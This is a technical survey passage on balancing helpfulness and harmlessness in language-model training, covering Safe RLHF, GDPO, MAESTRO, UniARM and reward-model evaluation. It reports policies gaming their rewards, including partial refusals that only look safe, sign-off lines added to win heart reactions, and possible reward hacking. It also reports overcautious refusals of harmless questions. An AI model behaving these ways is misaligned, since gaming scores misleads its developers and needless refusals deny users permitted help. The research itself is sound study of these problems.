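The study also provides almost no evidence about helpfulness and harmlessness. It included prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and found no interference there, but its harmlessness score came from a classifier that detects toxic language, so polite instructions for a crime could score nearly 1 out of 1. The model's average harmlessness score was 0.999 both before and after training. The helpfulness score was the number of words, up to 120.

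### A limit on harm

*Safe RLHF* replaces the fixed weight with a limit. The policy should be as helpful as possible while its average cost, as judged by the cost model, stays at or below a limit *b*:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le b$$

*R* is the helpfulness score and *C* is the cost. Reinforcement learning needs a reward to maximise, so the method uses a Lagrangian, a standard way to turn a limit into a penalty:

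$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \max_{\text{policy}} \; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \lambda \big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] - b\big)$$

The policy trains on a weighted sum, $R - \lambda C$, where the multiplier λ sets the weight on cost and changes during training. If we take each answer's cost to be its harmlessness score with the sign reversed, the costs in the running example are 0.5 for the full answer, −1.0 for the careful answer and −1.5 for the refusal. The full answer then scores highest when λ is below 0.67, the careful answer when λ is between 0.67 and 5, and the refusal when λ is above 5.

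After each update of the policy, the algorithm compares a moving average of the cost with the limit and adjusts the multiplier:

$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha \, \lambda \, (\text{average cost} - b)$$

The researchers' settings for their last round of training were a limit of −3, a learning rate α of 0.04 and a starting λ of 1. With invented average costs, three updates would look like this:

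| Update | Average cost | Distance above the limit | Old λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 1.08 | 1.18 |
| 3 | −5 | −2 | 1.18 | 1.07 |

The multiplier λ rises while the policy breaks the harm limit and falls once the policy is safer than required. The update rule changes the logarithm of λ, so λ can never become negative, which would reward harm.

The algorithm also divides the combined reward by 1 + λ. A λ of 1 gives each goal half the weight, and a λ of 4 gives helpfulness 20% and harmlessness 80%. Without this division, a large λ would make every update larger and weaken the penalty for drifting from the starting model relative to the reward.

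### What happened to Alpaca-7B

The researchers tested the method in 2023 on Alpaca-7B and named the resulting policies Beaver. They ran the process three times, collecting new labels and training new scorers each time. Before the second and third rounds, they looked for prompts that still produced harmful responses and added them to the training set. They also tightened the limit on average cost from 0 in the first round to −3 in the other two.

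Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% for the final policy. People and GPT-4 also compared the policies' responses in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. On the usual scale, a policy with a 400-point lead wins about 10 comparisons for every one it loses.

| Judge | Gain in helpfulness | Gain in harmlessness |
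|---|---|---|
| People | 363.86 | 237.98 |
| GPT-4 | 244.91 | 268.31 |

Based on the human ratings, the final policy should win about 89% of comparisons with Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. Both gains are large, but Alpaca-7B was easy to improve, with almost no safety training. Many of the evaluation prompts came from red-teaming or a list of harm categories, so the results are weaker evidence about ordinary requests.

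A harmlessness score can also reward the appearance of safety. When a researcher asked for the ideal murder weapon, the first Beaver policy said it could not answer but then discussed knives and guns. The researchers saw these partial refusals as an intermediate stage in learning both goals. The final policy refused properly, although it gave a confused reason and suggested contacting the police.

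To test whether the changing multiplier helped, *Safe RLHF* also trained policies with seven fixed weights on cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but produced smaller gains than the changing multiplier.

This is reasonable evidence that the multiplier saves developers from guessing a good weight, but a fixed weight might still do as well. In theory, if training found the best possible policy, some fixed weight would produce the same policy as the limit. Seven widely spaced values could easily miss that weight. The changing multiplier may also help in practice by reacting to problems during training, but the experiment can't separate this benefit from that of a better choice of weight.

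In another comparison, training on one overall preference per pair also made the policy more helpful, but it improved harmlessness much less than training with separate labels did.

### A safe average can include harmful responses

The researchers originally wanted every response to have a cost of 0 or less. They settled for a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about every possible response. Suppose nine responses have a cost of −5 and the tenth has a cost of 10. The average is −3.5, which meets a limit of −3, although one response in ten is harmful.

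The penalty still applies to each response, but its weight, λ, depends on the average cost across responses. If a policy refuses so often that its average cost is far below the limit, λ shrinks, and the occasional dangerous answer loses little reward.

Later methods address different parts of this problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* points out that the original method doesn't show how likely the trained policy is to meet its limit, and adds a guarantee that the policy will meet it with high probability. This protects against an average that looks safe only because of a lucky sample, but it doesn't rule out individual harmful responses.

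*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two other successors. RAD (2026) compares the whole distribution of costs with a reference distribution instead of comparing averages, which makes it harder for many very safe responses to offset a few very harmful ones. SafeDPO (2025) solves the constrained problem with supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning, which makes training simpler.

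Multipliers can also be unstable. If λ rises too slowly, the policy keeps breaking the limit, and if λ overshoots, the policy becomes too cautious until λ falls. Agnihotri (2025) writes in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* that Lagrangian methods often oscillate or enforce their constraints only weakly. Lu and Jiang saw weak enforcement in an instruction-following test, where their Lagrangian method had to keep the conciseness score at 0.85 or higher, but the policy ended at 0.58.

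Researchers have proposed at least two ways to avoid this. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of a changing multiplier. Agnihotri's method maximises one main objective, keeps the others above adjustable thresholds, and computes each update with a formula. The developer must still decide how much harm is acceptable in both methods.

### Comparing responses within a group

To compute an advantage, an algorithm has to know what reward to expect. PPO trains a second network, called a value model, to predict it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in 2024, avoids this extra network by sampling several responses to the same prompt and comparing each one with the group:

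$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

When there are several objectives, developers usually add the scores and then apply this formula to the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) showed that this can discard useful information. Their method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), instead applies the formula to each score separately and then adds the resulting advantages.

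Suppose a policy writes two responses to a prompt, and each can pass or fail on helpfulness and on harmlessness. A pass is worth 1 point. The first response fails on both goals, and the second passes on one or both:

| Second response passes on | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal | 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| Both goals | 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

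GRPO divides by the spread of the totals, which is twice as large in the second case, so the extra point doesn't increase the advantage. With GDPO, each goal passed contributes 0.71, so a response that passes on both gets twice the advantage of a response that passes on just one. GDPO then divides all the advantages by their spread across the whole batch of prompts, which keeps the updates at a steady size and preserves the two-to-one ratio.

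Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would also distinguish these two cases. But when Liu and colleagues at Nvidia tried this on a tool-calling task, the model failed to learn the required output format.

GDPO did better than GRPO in tests on calling software tools, mathematics and programming. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, it raised accuracy by up to 6.3% for one model and 2.3% for another. An automatic check can score most of the objectives in these tasks, such as a correct answer, a valid format or a short response. The tests did not include helpfulness or harmlessness.

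*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) used GDPO for a task closer to safety, training a language model to judge the behaviour of AI agents. The model had to identify how an agent failed, what real harm could follow and where the risk came from. But a judge can get all three right at once, so these objectives don't conflict the way helping and refusing often do.

### When the goals conflict directly

GDPO's advantage disappears if the two scores are exact opposites. Suppose the policy responds to a dangerous request with two full answers and one refusal. The full answers pass only on helpfulness and the refusal passes only on harmlessness, so the helpfulness scores are (1, 1, 0) and the harmlessness scores are (0, 0, 1).

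The helpfulness scores have a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.58, and the harmlessness scores have a mean of 0.33 and the same standard deviation. Applying the formula to each gives:

| Response | Helpfulness advantage | Harmlessness advantage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First full answer | 0.58 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Second full answer | 0.58 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Refusal | −1.15 | 1.15 | 0 |

With equal weights, the policy learns nothing from this group under GDPO, because the goals' advantages cancel when GDPO adds them. It also learns nothing under GRPO, because every response has a total of 1. Liu and colleagues at Nvidia use these same scores as an example in which GDPO would give nonzero advantages and preserve the difference between the responses, which is true of each goal's advantages but not of their equally weighted sum.

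Unequal weights break the tie. With weights of 0.51 on helpfulness and 0.49 on harmlessness, the GRPO totals differ by only 0.02, but dividing by their small spread gives advantages of 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15. GRPO would therefore push the policy to comply with the dangerous request as strongly as if harmlessness had no weight. GDPO gives advantages of 0.01, 0.01 and −0.02 before it normalises across the batch. This is a practical reason to prefer GDPO when the goals conflict and the weights are close.

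The group becomes more informative if it also contains a response that passes on both goals, such as a careful answer that leaves out the dangerous details. With equal weights, the advantages are then:

| Response | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Each full answer | −0.50 | −0.37 |
| Refusal | −0.50 | −0.63 |
| Careful answer | 1.50 | 1.37 |

Both methods strongly favour the careful answer. GDPO also marks the refusal down more than the full answers, because only one response failed on helpfulness while two failed on harmlessness. If the group had two refusals and one full answer, GDPO would mark the full answer down more. The effective balance between the goals therefore depends partly on which responses the policy writes, even if the developer keeps the weights fixed.

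Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD²PO*, tried to prevent the advantages from cancelling. The stricter version of their method removes every response whose advantages have opposite signs and shrinks the update for a prompt if few responses remain. In the group of four, only the careful answer would remain, so the update would shrink to a quarter of its size.

Unlike the original GDPO study, this one trained policies for helpfulness and harmlessness. These are the average scores over three sets of prompts, with higher being better:

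| Method | Llama 3.2 3B, helpfulness | Llama 3.2 3B, harmlessness | Qwen2.5 7B, helpfulness | Qwen2.5 7B, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.17 | 6.34 | 4.87 | 5.98 |
| GDPO | 5.22 | 6.30 | 5.06 | 6.14 |
| GD²PO, strict | 5.27 | 6.35 | 5.16 | 6.24 |

GDPO improved both scores for Qwen, but for Llama it raised helpfulness and slightly lowered harmlessness. GD²PO had the highest average in every column. The differences for Llama are very small, though, and the results have no error bars. The scores also come from the same reward models used to train the policies, so part of the gain could be reward hacking.

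Liu and colleagues at Alibaba also measured how often a response had advantages with opposite signs. These conflicts faded early for some models in tool calling, but persisted throughout training with helpfulness and harmlessness.

Removing these responses has a drawback for safety. A full answer to a dangerous request will often have a positive helpfulness advantage and a negative harmlessness advantage. GD²PO would remove it, so the policy would get no direct signal to stop writing such answers and would have to learn from any better responses in the group.

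### Putting one goal first

A developer can also settle direct conflicts by making one reward depend on another. Liu and colleagues at Nvidia describe such conditioned rewards, which replace $r_k$ with the product

$$r_k \cdot \mathbb{1}[r_l \ge t]$$

The second factor is 1 or 0, so the policy receives reward *k* only if it reaches the threshold *t* on reward *l*. This is similar to the anchor that Li and colleagues proposed for combining scores.

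In the group with two full answers and a refusal, making one score conditional on the other breaks the tie by giving one objective priority. If helpfulness counts only when the response passes on harmlessness, the full answers lose their helpfulness points and the refusal gets an advantage of 1.15. If harmlessness counts only when the response passes on helpfulness, the refusal loses its harmlessness point and gets an advantage of −1.15.

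In the mathematics experiments, making the easier reward depend on the harder one improved the more important objective more than raising its weight did. When one objective was much easier than the other, the model tended to optimize the easier one whatever the weights were, so the researchers recommend this conditioning.

The advice to make the easier objective depend on the harder one could be dangerous here. Refusing is usually easier than writing a good answer, so the reward for harmlessness would depend on helpfulness, and a dangerous full answer would receive more reward than a refusal. A developer who cares most about preventing harm should make the reward for helpfulness depend on harmlessness, even though harmlessness is easier. The policy could then receive some reward by always refusing, but a careful answer would still receive more.

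### Correlated rewards

The relationship between the scores also affects the size of each update. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total, which for two rewards is

$$\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the two scores and ρ is their correlation. The denominator is smaller when the scores tend to move in opposite directions than when they tend to rise together, so the same difference in the total produces a larger advantage.

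Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) noticed in *CorrGRPO* that a score with a wide range can dominate this denominator. In their example with three rewards, the one with the largest scale accounted for about 91% of the variance of the total, although it was almost unrelated to the other two. Their method keeps the numerator but uses only the correlations in the denominator. For two rewards with correlation $\rho$, the denominator becomes $\sqrt{2 + 2\rho}$. This is 1.95 when $\rho$ is 0.9 and 0.45 when $\rho$ is −0.9, so the same difference in the total counts more than four times as much in the second case, where the goals conflict.

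In programming tests, CorrGRPO solved more problems on average than GRPO and GDPO at all four model sizes. Its lead over GRPO ranged from 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points. Hu and colleagues also report that CorrGRPO better balances usefulness and security in AI agents, a trade-off closer to the one between helpfulness and harmlessness. These agents have to follow legitimate requests but resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

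CorrGRPO doesn't solve the problem of direct conflict. Its numerator is still the difference between a response's total and the group's average total, which is zero for all three responses in the earlier example. A score with a wide range can still dominate the numerator.

### Meta's test with real users

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three separate reward models. One scored helpfulness, one scored safety, and the third predicted whether a user would react to the response with a heart emoji. Users of Meta's chatbot reacted this way to about 0.1% of messages.

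The team kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and trained three versions with different weights on the heart score. They then assigned real users at random to one of the versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts:

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% |

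Both of the other versions scored lower than the baseline on helpfulness and safety. The higher weight reduced helpfulness more than the lower one did, but the loss in safety was about the same. This is good evidence from a real product that adding an objective can reduce performance on the old ones, even if their weights stay the same. The aggressive version also learned to add endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which raised the score without making the response more useful.

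Users rarely gave hearts to refusals, even when refusing was right, so the heart score sometimes penalised refusals. The team tried to filter such cases out of the training data, but this helped very little. They relied on the safety reward to counteract the penalty.

Meta gave each reward model its own set of prompts instead of adding the three scores for every response. The safety model scored responses to adversarial prompts, and the helpfulness model scored responses to ordinary instructions and reasoning problems. The researchers found it important to use each model only on the kind of prompt it was suited to, but this separation means that training may never weigh the two goals on the same response.

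### OpenAI's safe completions

Before GPT-5, OpenAI's models learned mainly when to refuse, and small changes in wording could determine whether they answered. Yuan and colleagues asked the earlier model o3 for the current, battery and wiring needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge. It gave a full calculation when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused a slightly blunter request for the same information. GPT-5 withheld the numbers but suggested safety standards, the manufacturer's data and certified equipment.

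The new training has two stages. The model first learns from examples to answer fully, give only safe general guidance, or refuse and suggest an alternative. Reinforcement learning then uses the product of each response's helpfulness and safety scores.

The researchers compared this method with refusal training in two ways. They trained a controlled pair of models that differed only in their safety training, and they also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. Outside reviewers judged responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policies:

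| Model | Judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. In the controlled pair, the new training made the model much more helpful and left it about as safe. Automatic grading showed a similar pattern on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. Helpfulness improved most on malicious prompts, where the new model offered warnings and alternatives instead of a bare refusal. In the controlled pair, the new model was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour.

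GPT-5 Thinking's mistakes also tended to be less serious than o3's. On prompts about dangerous biology, graders rated 14.7% of its unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This is consistent with a reward that decreases as violations become more severe, although GPT-5's other improvements may explain some of the difference.

The controlled pair is strong evidence for the new training as a whole, but not for multiplying the scores in particular. The two models differed in both their first-stage examples and their rewards, and the reward for safe completions also gave credit for useful alternatives to a refusal. OpenAI did not report a version that used the same scores in a weighted sum or under a limit like the one in *Safe RLHF*. Either might have produced much of the same improvement.

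## Can the balance be changed after training?

Training towards one fixed balance gives every user the same compromise between helpfulness and harmlessness. A poison control centre and a homework helper for children may need different answers to the paracetamol question, and a developer might want one model to serve both. Training a separate policy for each weighting works but takes a lot of computing time. In the October 2026 study *Which Preferences to Train On?*, eleven such policies took about 102 hours to train on an A100 graphics processor. The study's own method, MAESTRO, covered the same range with one model in about nine hours.

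Most of this research assumes that the user chooses the weights. That suits a matter of taste such as humour, but someone who wants help with a crime would set harmlessness to zero. One of MAESTRO's sample prompts reads "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful. How can I make a bomb?", and a user could swap the numbers. A developer could instead set the weights, or let customers choose them subject to a minimum weight for harmlessness.

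### Averaging trained models

Rewarded soups (2023) starts with two copies of the same language model. The developer trains one copy only for helpfulness and the other only for harmlessness, then averages their parameters using the desired weight *w*:

$$\theta(w) = w\,\theta_{\text{help}} + (1-w)\,\theta_{\text{harmless}}$$

If a parameter is 0.2 in the helpful policy and 0.6 in the harmless one, a weighted average with 0.75 on helpfulness gives 0.3. Averaging every parameter this way requires no further training and produces a single ordinary model.

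The copies must have the same architecture and starting point, because otherwise the same parameter could have a different function in each. Even then, averaging the parameters does not necessarily average the behaviour, and the halfway model's answers are not checked during training. Bone Soups (2025) trains each copy on a skewed mixture of the goals, such as 70% and 30%, and uses those proportions to work out how to merge the copies. In MAESTRO's comparison, this often beat rewarded soups, but the range of balances collapsed at some proportions, including the 60% recommended in the Bone Soups paper.

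### Putting the balance in the prompt

Rewards-in-Context (2024) uses a single model. The developer scores every response in a dataset on each goal, writes those scores into the prompt, and fine-tunes the model to reproduce the response. After training, the developer writes the scores they want into the prompt. Someone must first convert a weighting into target scores, which requires knowing the range of each score, and no response may exist that reaches all the targets at once. Directional preference alignment (2024) also uses the prompt, but to state the user's preference between the goals instead of target scores.

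Newer methods train the model on its own responses. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* introduced one such method, MI-EPO, in July 2026. It draws a random weighting of the goals, puts it in the prompt, and has the model write two responses. Reward models pick the better response for each goal, and each goal's training loss counts in proportion to its weight.

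A second loss discourages the policy from giving the same response under a different weighting. If the policy wrote the full answer about paracetamol when helpfulness had a weight of 0.9, training might make that answer less likely at a weight of 0.1. This loss doesn't use the reward models, so it makes responses under different weightings more distinct but doesn't directly improve them.

MAESTRO uses reinforcement learning and adjusts which weightings the policy is trained on. In each round, it runs eight prompts with different weightings, then draws the weightings for the next 64 prompts more often from the region where the policy's weighted scores were low.

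Training on a fixed spread of weightings can neglect the hard ones. Suppose 10% of weightings are hard. One policy scores 1.1 on the easy weightings and 0.4 on the hard ones, and another scores 1.0 and 0.5. The first has the higher average, 1.03 against 0.95, but the second does better on the hard weightings.

Asking for a certain balance had much less effect on a model that had not been trained to adjust it. Given the same prompts, a MAESTRO policy covered a range four to five times as wide as its base model did, even on a pair of goals it had not been trained on. The base model was LLaMA-2-7B, though, and current models probably follow such instructions better.

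### Steering one word at a time

*GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) steers a language model as it generates text, without changing the model's weights. An ordinary reward model can't do this well because it is trained to score only complete responses. One workaround is to continue the text from each of ten candidate tokens (words or parts of words) and score the results, but this took 131 seconds to produce 128 tokens, compared with 7 seconds for GenARM.

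GenARM's reward model is itself a language model, and its score for a response is the sum of the log-probabilities it gives to each token:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the next token and $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses, but the sum also gives a score for each token. In principle, this form is as general as an ordinary reward, because subtracting the right amount for each prompt turns any ordinary reward into a log-probability without changing the best policy.

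With one such reward model for each goal, the probability of the next token is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{base}} \cdot \pi_{\text{help}}^{\,a} \cdot \pi_{\text{harmless}}^{\,b}$$

where *a* and *b* are the weights. Suppose a response to a risky request can begin with only "Sure" or "Sorry". The base model gives "Sure" a probability of 60%, the helpfulness model gives it 80%, and the harmlessness model gives it 10%. The developer can change the result without training anything:

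| Weight on helpfulness | Weight on harmlessness | "Sure" | "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 25% | 75% |

The reward models can be much smaller than the model they steer. Xu and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter reward models to guide a 65-billion-parameter version of Alpaca, which they lacked the resources to train. But the developer needs access to the large model's token probabilities, and every reward model has to run for every token generated.

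*UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate reward models with one. This model computes features from the text, then scales and shifts them according to the weighting. A feature with a value of 2.0 might become 2.9 when harmlessness matters most and 1.2 when helpfulness does. During training, the method draws random weightings and, for each one, adds the losses for the individual goals to a loss for the overall winner under that weighting. When steering a 13-billion-parameter model towards three goals, UniARM took 8.7 seconds to produce 128 tokens, compared with 18.6 for GenARM.

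### Measuring a range of balances

To test an adjustable model, researchers usually try about eleven weightings and record the average helpfulness and harmlessness scores for each. The Pareto front is the set of results for which no other result scores higher on one measure without scoring lower on the other. Hypervolume, the most common summary of a front, is the area between the front and a chosen reference point.

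Suppose one setting scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, another scores 1 and 2, and the reference point is zero on both. Both settings are on the front. They cover rectangles with areas of 3 and 2, which overlap by 1, so the hypervolume is 4. With a reference point of −1 on both, the hypervolume would be 10. Hypervolumes from different papers can therefore be compared only if the papers use the same scoring method and reference point.

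Hypervolume also ignores whether the model follows the weights. In the example, a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness should produce the first result and a weight of 0.1 the second. If the model got them the wrong way round, the hypervolume would still be 4. Researchers therefore also report the inner product, which multiplies each score by its requested weight, adds the results, and averages over the weightings. MAESTRO's tests add the lowest weighted score and the gap between the highest and the lowest:

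| | Hypervolume | Inner product | Lowest weighted score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the weights | 4 | 2.35 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Reverses them | 4 | 1.15 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The model that gets everything backwards has the smaller gap, so a small gap is good only if the lowest score is high.

### What the newest methods achieved

Xie and colleagues tested UniARM on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model to steer two sizes of Alpaca. PARM, the strongest earlier method in the test, also uses one reward model but has separate parameters for each goal.

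| Method | 7B, hypervolume | 7B, inner product | 65B, hypervolume | 65B, inner product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 68.54 | 1.61 | – | – |
| GenARM | 97.68 | 1.78 | 111.72 | 1.99 |
| PARM | 108.95 | 2.75 | 120.85 | 3.52 |
| UniARM | 129.16 | 3.58 | 131.81 | 3.76 |

UniARM led in every column. Most of its advantage over PARM came from the new architecture, since it still reached a hypervolume of 123.53 when trained without the loss for the overall winner. On Anthropic's conversations, with humour as a third goal, its hypervolume was only 5.4% above PARM's. Xie and colleagues also used open-source reward models to label the training pairs, so a high result partly shows how well UniARM learned those models' preferences. They did not report a worst-case measure.

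MI-EPO's main baseline was MO-ODPO, which is essentially the same method without the second loss. With Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, MI-EPO raised the hypervolume from 1.54 to 2.70 and the inner product from 0.82 to 1.01. The gains were much smaller with Qwen3-8B on Anthropic's conversations, where the hypervolume rose from 1.68 to 1.98 and the inner product from 0.64 to 0.68.

The MI-EPO experiments also measured how widely scores varied under a single weighting. With Alpaca, this spread fell from 0.62 to 0.29. The researchers take this as a sign of more stable control, but stock replies could also reduce the spread. The study did not measure the worst-served weighting.

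MAESTRO's tests do. These are averages over five training runs with LLaMA-2-7B on BeaverTails:

| Method | Hypervolume | Inner product | Lowest weighted score | Gap | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 2.03 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 | 2.00 | at least 18.8 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 2.16 | 20.1 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 1.25 | 20.4 |
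| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 1.16 | 9.0 |

Panacea (2024) builds the weighting into the model's parameters and trains on a fixed spread of weightings. MAESTRO did best on every measure, and its lowest weighted score was nearly twice that of its closest rival. Its Pareto front also matched or beat that of the eleven separately trained policies. A policy trained for a single weighting should be hard to beat at that weighting, so those eleven had probably not reached their best possible scores.

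The choice of weightings explains only part of MAESTRO's success on helpfulness and harmlessness. When the researchers trained the same model on Anthropic's data with fixed spreads of weightings, a spread concentrated near equal weights covered as wide a range of the two goals as MAESTRO did, but its scores across that range were somewhat lower. The same spread did very badly on humour and helpfulness, where adapting the weightings helped much more.

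Results also depend on the setup. MO-ODPO was the best of the older methods in the MI-EPO experiments, but the version tested in MAESTRO hardly responded to the weights. MAESTRO suggests that MO-ODPO needs a base model whose responses already differ on both goals.

### The scorers behind the fronts

All these fronts depend on the reward models that score the responses. MAESTRO's experiments used two small reward models built on GPT-2 large, both to train the language model and to score its responses. One was trained on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and the other on its harmlessness comparisons. *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) used the same pair in several of its tests and reports that their accuracy was nearly 0.8.

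Ray2333, who released the scorers, reports 73.7% accuracy for the harmlessness scorer in *gpt2 large harmless reward model* and 72.6% for the helpfulness scorer. These figures are respectable given Anthropic's noisy labels, but they come from comparisons like those in the training data. They don't show how well the scorers judge responses from a policy trained to maximize their scores.

The two scorers also often disagree. On responses from a model trained for neither goal, they ranked only 26% of pairs in the same order, while unrelated scorers would agree on about 50%. One score therefore tends to fall when the other rises, so a policy could cover a wide range of trade-offs between them largely by refusing more often as the weight on harmlessness increases.

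On Anthropic's prompts, when harmlessness had a high weight, policies refused questions such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness scorer used in training rewarded these refusals, while a different harmlessness scorer penalised them. MAESTRO therefore treats BeaverTails as the cleaner test, because its prompts are harmful and a refusal is the right response. This also means that BeaverTails can't show whether a policy refuses too much.

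A wider front is good evidence that changing the weights moves the responses in the intended direction, as measured by these scorers. It is weaker evidence that the responses at intermediate weights are good, because a policy can also get middling averages on both goals by fully answering half the prompts and refusing the rest, without ever writing a careful answer. Mixing two policies this way can only produce average scores on the straight line between theirs, so a front that bulges well beyond that line is more convincing evidence of good intermediate responses.

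Individual responses also show the effect of changing the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, MAESTRO listed several with all the weight on helpfulness and refused with all the weight on harmlessness. With equal weights, it listed animals and advised checking local laws and getting a licence.

As a stronger test, the MAESTRO paper rescored the existing responses with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but Rewards-in-Context fell far behind the methods trained with reinforcement learning. MAESTRO's lead therefore doesn't depend entirely on one pair of reward models. Rewards-in-Context seems to have overfit to the reward models used in its training.

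Xu and colleagues had GPT-4, a much stronger judge, compare each method's responses to 500 prompts with those of the original Alpaca-7B, judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately. GenARM achieved better trade-offs between the two than rewarded soups, and about as good as policies retrained for each weighting. This supports steering the model token by token, but it doesn't test UniARM's later improvements.

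Li and colleagues combine small modules extracted from single-goal policies. They report that GPT-4's judgements closely matched their reward model scores, but they averaged GPT-4's win rates over helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. A method could get a good average by producing funny and helpful responses, so the match is weak evidence that the small harmlessness scorer measures harm accurately.

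## Do several scores make a reward model easier to inspect and harder to game?

Besides balancing goals, developers give two reasons for splitting a reward model's score. It lets a person see why a response scored well, and it stops a policy from getting a high score by exploiting a single flaw. Length is the usual example. If a single-score model scores the padded explanation of Schrödinger's cat higher, a developer can't tell from the score that length was the cause. With a separate verbosity score, the developer could see that the padded version gained on verbosity but not on correctness. They could then correct for length, as ArmoRM does by subtracting part of the verbosity score from the others.

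Both arguments assume that each score measures what its name says. The second also assumes that the policy has no other flaw to find.

### Training an overall score with attribute scores

SMORM, a method that *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* introduced in July 2025, tests the second argument most directly. It puts two heads on one language model. The first returns an overall score and learns from preference pairs. The second returns a score for each attribute and learns from grades, such as HelpSteer2's five. Training minimises the sum of the two losses:

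$$L = -\log \sigma\big(w_S \cdot [h(x,y_c) - h(x,y_r)]\big) + \lVert W_M h(x',y') - g \rVert^2$$

Here *h* is the final hidden state, $w_S$ and $W_M$ are the weights of the two heads, and *g* is the list of grades for a response *y′* to a prompt *x′*. The graded responses don't have to come from the preference pairs. SMORM also trains the language model, which ArmoRM keeps frozen, so both losses change the shared representation. Training on the grades is meant to make this representation separate correct responses from merely long ones, so that the overall head uses this distinction.

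A developer can use the overall score, the average of the attribute scores, or the average of both. The paper offers a theorem to explain why the overall score might be enough by itself. For *K* attributes with predicted scores $r_k$ and an overall score $r_S$, it states that

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(x,y) \ge c \cdot r_S(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

For example, if *c* is 0.5 and ε is 0.2, a response with an overall score of 2 must have an average attribute score of at least 0.8. The main assumption is that the overall score is positively correlated with the attribute grades, summed over all the attributes. The researchers consider this reasonable because people usually prefer responses with better grades.

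The theorem is a weak guarantee for harmlessness. Attribute scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −4 also average 0.8, so a response could meet the bound while failing badly on one attribute. Likewise, the assumption allows harmlessness to correlate negatively with the overall score if the other attributes make up for it. The theorem also doesn't keep ε small, and with a large ε the bound rules out very little. Finally, the theorem applies to the scores the heads predict, so it doesn't protect against a mistake that both heads make.

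### Tests against a gold scorer

Researchers often detect reward hacking with a gold scorer, a stronger reward model that they keep out of training and treat as a stand-in for true quality. If the training score rises while the gold score falls, the policy is probably exploiting the training score.

The SMORM experiments used a gold scorer with 7 billion parameters. The policy was a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, as were the reward models in the first set of tests. These reward models were trained on 80,000 Skywork preference pairs and HelpSteer2 grades, but the test prompts came from Unified-Feedback, a different collection. The researchers ran best-of-n with up to 405 responses per prompt, and PPO with no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

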